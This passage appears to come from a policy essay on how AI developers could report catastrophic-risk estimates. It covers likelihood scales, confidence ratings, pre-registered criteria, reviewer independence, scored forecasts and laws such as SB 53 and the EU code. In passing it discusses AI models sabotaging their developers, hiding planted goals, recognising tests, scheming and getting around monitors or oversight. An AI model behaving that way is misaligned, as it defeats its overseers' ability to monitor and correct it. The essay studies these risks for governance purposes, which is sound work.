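The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave its authors new guidance on uncertainty in 2010. American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version has a similar scale:

| Climate panel | Range | ICD 203 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
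| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" under ICD 203 but only "unlikely" under the climate guidance, so a developer that borrows these terms has to print their numeric ranges too. Each range should appear beside the term, not only in a glossary at the front of the report, because readers in the experiments on climate reports understood the terms better that way.

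Neither scale suits catastrophic risk, because most of the disagreement is about probabilities near zero. The climate panel would call both 1 in 200 and 1 in 10 million "exceptionally unlikely", and ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1%. A scale for AI reports could use tenfold steps, such as "low" for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and "very low" for 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On that scale, Anthropic's August change would have meant roughly a tenfold rise, or less if the estimate had only just crossed the boundary.

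No AI developer has to use such a scale. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but they can give either a percentage range or a single word such as "moderate". Anthropic announced in its public log of policy changes in February 2026 that its new reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy itself calls for an overall assessment without requiring a number.

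### Separating likelihood from confidence

The climate panel also has its authors rate the evidence behind a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, which the panel warns are not probabilities. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a phrase such as "low confidence that an attack is unlikely" could mean either that an attack may well happen or that little is known about it.

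If one estimate of 1% comes from 10,000 realistic trials and another from a meeting of three engineers, one more month of testing will hardly change the first but could change the second to 0.01% or 20%. Someone deciding whether to delay a release to learn more needs to know which kind of estimate they have.

A good report would include both a confidence grade and the probability that its argument is unsound. A grade such as "limited evidence" describes the support for an estimate, but readers can't use it in a calculation. If the report also gives a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, readers can use that figure to correct the stated risk.

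Critics of numerical estimates usually object that readers will trust the numbers more than the evidence deserves, as Graydon and Holloway fear for calculated confidence. The climate guidance partly answers this by letting scientists describe the evidence and the agreement without giving a likelihood when they understand a process too poorly. AI developers would be tempted to use this exemption constantly, so a company that uses it should not be allowed to call the risk "very low" instead. If it cannot say whether the risk is nearer 1% or 1 in a million, it has no basis for that description either.

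### How accurate the analysts were

In 2014, the psychologist David Mandel and the former intelligence official Alan Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The forecasts had numerical probabilities, so the researchers could compare them with what happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and they were well calibrated. Their main error was underconfidence, as they gave probabilities closer to 50% than their skill justified.

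The underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. This reverses the pattern in quiz experiments, where people are most overconfident on hard questions. Analysts may be more cautious when a confident mistake would embarrass them in front of a minister. They seldom gave probabilities between 40% and 60%, though, so they were not simply hedging.

This is some evidence against the fear that using numbers makes experts reckless, but the study had no comparison group that used only words, so it doesn't prove that numbers made the analysts accurate. The forecasts were also about political events that happen fairly often, while an AI risk report is about an unprecedented catastrophe and is written by a company that usually wants to release its product.

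Mandel and Barnes also removed much of the underconfidence in analysts' forecasts by adjusting the probabilities to match how often such events had happened. For example, if events that analysts call 80% likely happen 90% of the time, and those they call 20% likely happen 10% of the time, an editor can change 80% to 90% and 20% to 10% in the next set of forecasts. A developer could correct its own forecasts in the same way, but only after building up a record of numerical forecasts.

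### Rewriting "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic gave this rating to sabotage by its models in February 2026. To rewrite it, one first has to decide what event the rating describes. Anthropic said that it was prioritising sabotage that would greatly raise the chance of a later global catastrophe, for example by half. Suppose that a catastrophe would otherwise have a 2% chance, and that sabotage would raise this to 3%. A 1% chance of sabotage then adds only

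0.01 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, to the chance of catastrophe. "Very low" could describe either figure, and they differ by a factor of 100.

Reports should also state the baseline for each risk rating. Anthropic said its report would discuss both the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The summary table gave one rating for each danger, with no indication of which of the two it measured.

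With invented figures, a fuller version might read:

> If our argument is sound, the chance that Claude Opus 4.6 commits sabotage of this kind between March and August 2026 is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. We think there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case we would put the risk at 1%. Our overall estimate is therefore between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 700. The evidence is limited and comes mostly from tests that the model may recognise. We would raise the estimate if outside testers found that the model could hide a planted goal in more than a fifth of attempts.

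The overall figures come from the correction for model uncertainty:

0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005 and 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0015.

The range shrinks from a factor of 100 to a factor of three, because the chance that the argument is wrong adds 1 in 2,000 to the risk however strong the argument is otherwise. But this narrow range treats the 5% and the 1% as exact. If the chance of an unsound argument could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the risk in that case anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the overall estimate runs from about 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 90. The same evidence could also lead to a report of "very low but not negligible" risk, which sounds much more reassuring than this range.

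A reporting rule could require developers to state the chance that their safety argument is wrong. No law or company policy requires this now, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. Developers would have to guess the figure, and they could choose a small one to get a low total risk estimate. Readers could at least see the figure and replace it with their own.

### Saying in advance what would change the rating

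A developer that decides what test results mean after seeing them can usually find an interpretation that supports the rating it wanted. Clinical trials had the same problem. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that, among large American trials of treatments for heart disease, 17 of the 30 published before 2000 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, only 2 found one. Earlier researchers could choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing all of them, though registration may not explain the whole fall, because medicine was changing in other ways.

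In its pilot review, METR similarly suggested that Anthropic specify which evidence was critical, meaning that its conclusion would change if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Under a comparable rule in the EU code, the report that signatories send to the EU's AI Office on each model must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

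In its policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research is the most definite. Anthropic says a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. AI could also cross it by doubling the rate of progress, compared with both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. For example, if progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by 9 each year, doubling the rate would mean multiplying it by 81, or two years of progress in one.

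Thresholds need careful wording. The February version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. Under that reading, Claude Opus 4.6 might already have reached the threshold, judging by the productivity gains that staff reported in February.

OpenAI's proposed rules for training include similar triggers. In September 2026, OpenAI said structured safety documentation should be required before its most advanced models continue reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set levels that would block further work. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news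 article, adds that training should pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. A newly found problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, should also trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

A developer that lists in advance what evidence would change its risk rating should still be able to change the rating for other reasons, since unanticipated evidence will sometimes matter more than the evidence it listed. But it should have to explain the change. Clinical trial registries work similarly. Researchers can change their plans, and the registry keeps the old version and the date of the change.

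### Publishing how the tests were run

A score is hard to interpret without the test conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets at each question. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any one attempt. Its expected score is 30% with one attempt per question, but 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% if it gets ten independent attempts and the developer counts a question as solved when any of them succeeds.

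In 2025, researchers proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, to make such choices visible. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, developers should explain which danger a test is meant to measure, how they graded it, what they did to get the model's best performance, how people performed on the same task and how the result affected their conclusion. The standard includes a three-page template.

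Nobody has shown that STREAM makes developers' conclusions more accurate. There is indirect evidence that such standards improve reporting from CONSORT, a checklist for reporting clinical trials. A 2012 review compared trials in journals that endorsed the checklist with trials in journals that didn't. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. More complete reporting helps readers recognize bad trials, even though it doesn't improve the trials themselves.

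If developers object that some details could help somebody build a weapon or copy their methods, a report can leave those details out and mark where it has done so. Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. In the pilot review, METR found the redactions justified but recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about how much more capable Claude Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The final report then disclosed that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in computing power, without giving the estimate, so readers could see that the claim had unpublished support and that an outsider had examined it.

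### Outside review and who chooses the reviewer

METR's reviews have already led Anthropic to correct its reports. However, the current policy requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its redactions prevent readers of the public version from judging its conclusions. A fully public report on an extremely capable model therefore needs no outside review, and neither does a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but that review may be private.

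The timing of outside reviews limits what they can achieve. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve a report before sharing it with the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to finish reviews before the board considers a report, and may require this later. Until it does, reviewers can end up criticising a decision that executives have already made.

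Reviewers must say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how to reduce the risk. They don't have to grade the severity of each problem, as METR does, or give their own probability. If they did both, readers could see whether a reviewer who accepts "very low" has the same number in mind as the developer. The policy lets reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, so it doesn't allow a general veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report.

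Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and they can't have a financial interest in the company. A two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that the choice of reviewer matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

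AI developers could pay into a common fund that assigns reviewers to their reports. Checking the reviewers' work would be harder than checking a pollution audit, because nobody can measure the true chance of a catastrophe the way an inspector can remeasure emissions. The fund could still have a second reviewer grade the same report independently. Qualified reviewers are also scarce, and random assignment might send a report on biological weapons to a computer security specialist. Choosing at random from a list of suitable reviewers would avoid most of that problem.

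Under OpenAI's training guidelines, as 卜 describes them, another member of the team writes a dissent report after looking for flaws in the safety case and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and each can stop the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case, much like the risk owner in Feakins and colleagues' proposal. Auditors should have enough access to check the argument.

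A colleague who writes a dissent report knows the system better than most outsiders but has to keep working with the people they criticise. Publishing the dissent would help readers judge how seriously the company took it. The guidelines include a narrower promise of public disclosure after investigations of serious incidents, and they cover only training. In November, OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, up to public release, and that an internal advisory group "may" review its decisions.

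Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in outside critics whose explicit job is to find flaws in a company's safety case. This could complement a dissent report, since outsiders may notice assumptions that everyone inside the company shares.

### Predictions that somebody can score

A risk report could include predictions that can be checked before the next report is published. A developer might give a 5% chance that one of its models will gain unauthorised access to an outside computer system within six months, or a 30% chance that an outside team will find a way to disable its main monitor within two weeks of trying. Anthropic's successful forecast about jailbreaks was a prediction of this kind, but a single prediction isn't enough to establish a track record.

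Twenty can begin to. If a developer gives 20 independent events a 5% chance each, it should expect one to happen. The chance of four or more is

1 − (0.358 + 0.377 + 0.189 + 0.060) ≈ 1.6%,

where the figures in brackets are the chances of zero, one, two and three events. Four events would therefore be a strong sign of overconfidence. If one weakness could cause several of them, such as a faulty test environment, four would be much less surprising.

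Developers could game this scoring system by predicting only things they already know. A company that gives a 1% chance to each of 50 absurd events will get an excellent Brier score without demonstrating any skill. An outside body could choose the questions and ask independent forecasters to answer them too, so that a developer would earn credit only for beating those forecasters.

Preventing a developer from influencing the outcomes is harder. A company that predicts it will find few incidents can improve its score by not looking for them. Predictions should therefore concern the results of a fixed search, such as an outsider's review of a random sample of the company's logs. Even then, staff might focus on whatever the questions cover and neglect other dangers.

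A bad score on these predictions would be more informative than a good one, because a company that is often surprised by its own systems has less reason to trust its estimate of the worst outcomes. A good score wouldn't confirm a rating of "very low", since accuracy on short-range questions had no consistent relationship with beliefs about catastrophe in the forecasting tournament.

#### A log of changed ratings

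Anthropic keeps a public list of changes to its policy, with marked-up versions of recent revisions, but no similar list for its ratings. Anyone who wants to follow the misalignment rating through 2026 has to collect it from seven documents. The EU code requires signatories to attach a changelog to each updated report, explaining how and why the report changed, but the full reports go to the regulator, not the public.

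A useful log would also include the reason for each change. A rating can rise because a new model is more dangerous, because there is new evidence, because the company has redefined the risk or because the old rating was a mistake. Anthropic's ratings rose for at least three of these reasons in 2026, and such a log would have recorded which reason applied to each rise.

With numbers, readers could also check whether a developer has left a predictable rise out of its current estimate. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that new evidence will raise the estimate to 1%, because

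0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0% = 0.1%.

If staff privately think there is a 30% chance of such a rise, their current estimate should already be at least 0.3%. This applies only while the models stay the same.

### What the laws require

Most legal rules require disclosure but let developers choose the form of their risk estimates. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new advanced model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closely modeled on California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

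The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to have independent evaluators test their models. The requirement doesn't apply if a model is no riskier than one that has already passed such an assessment, or if the signatory has searched and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when assessing the risk.

These laws and the companies' policies use different definitions. California law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's policy sets a much higher threshold and leaves the legal definition to separate documents. A company could therefore truthfully publish two different estimates of "catastrophic" risk for the same model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both the Californian and the European categories.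 The framework covers released models and, in some cases, internal ones that might get around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal practices, some of which go beyond the law.

California also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could discourage the precision that better reporting needs, because "1 in 10,000" is easier for a prosecutor to challenge than "very low". The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That should protect an honest estimate, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer the vague phrase.

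In 1995, the US Congress gave companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out to be wrong, provided the forecasts come with meaningful warnings. A 2001 study by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies published more earnings and sales forecasts in the year after the change. A similar rule could protect AI developers that publish a numerical range for their risk estimates, their reasons and the evidence that would change their minds. Requiring all developers to publish numbers would have a stronger effect, because a vague answer would then break the rule.

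### When no argument is good enough

Even with better reporting rules, a company may have no convincing safety case to report. Some safety researchers doubt that any company could write one for AI systems that outperform top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, at least if such systems arrive within a few years.

To show that its total contribution to existential risk is below 0.25%, a company would have to keep its models safe from the most capable state hackers, which would be extremely difficult in the time available. It would also have to rule out deceptive alignment, often called *scheming*. On one sceptical estimate, even unusually favourable evidence would leave about a 3% chance of scheming. Reaching 0.25% would then require safeguards that cut the danger from a scheming model by a factor of 12. The same estimate gives a 40% chance that even a tenfold cut is impossible for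 a company that must stay competitive.

A company in this position would probably continue anyway, for fear of being overtaken. Requiring it to produce a convincing safety case could encourage it to overstate its evidence. On this view, developers should instead publish plain analyses of the risk and spend more effort on tests that could produce clear evidence of danger.

This is a serious objection to making release depend on a safety case, but not to the reporting rules, because none of them requires the risk to be low. A company could report that "we cannot show that the risk is below 5%" and still comply. Anthropic already promises in its policy to acknowledge significant risks, even when it adds little to the risks its competitors create. GovAI thinks, on balance, that being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments that companies won't follow. In *Responsible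 Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy welcomes the end of some old requirements that they felt "were distorting our safety efforts".

Reporting a risk honestly does not by itself reduce it. Anthropic promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses a significant lead. The company says third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's argument is adequate, through regulation or, in the meantime, voluntary standards.

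Barrett and colleagues point out that carmakers and aircraft software developers have standards for how much safety work a given level of risk demands, while AI developers have to decide this for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. A common scale for ratings would be a fairly easy first step for that body because it would require no new research, and it would let readers compare companies.

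The table sorts the rules by the evidence for them. "Tested" means that researchers have measured a benefit in another field. Nobody has yet measured one for AI risk reports.

| Status | Rule | Evidence or precedent | Who asks it of AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Print a range beside each rating word | Readers understood climate reports better | Nobody |
| Tested | Score numerical predictions and correct for past errors | Correction reduced underconfidence in intelligence forecasts | Nobody |
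| Tested | Have someone else choose and pay the reviewer | Randomised trial of pollution auditors | Nobody |
| Used in other fields | State likelihood and confidence separately | Climate panel and US intelligence agencies | Nobody |
| Used in other fields | Name in advance what would change the conclusion | Registration of clinical trials | EU code; OpenAI's guidelines, for training |
| Used in other fields | Publish full details of tests | Reporting checklist for clinical trials | EU code, in reports to the regulator |
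| Used in other fields | Keep a dated log of changes and reasons | Clinical trial registries | EU code, for model reports |
| Only proposed | State the chance that the argument is wrong and the resulting total | Probability theory | Nobody |
| Only proposed | Use a common rating scale in steps of ten | None | Nobody |
| Only proposed as a requirement | Publish outside reviews that grade each problem | METR's reviews | Anthropic requires some reviews, but no grades |
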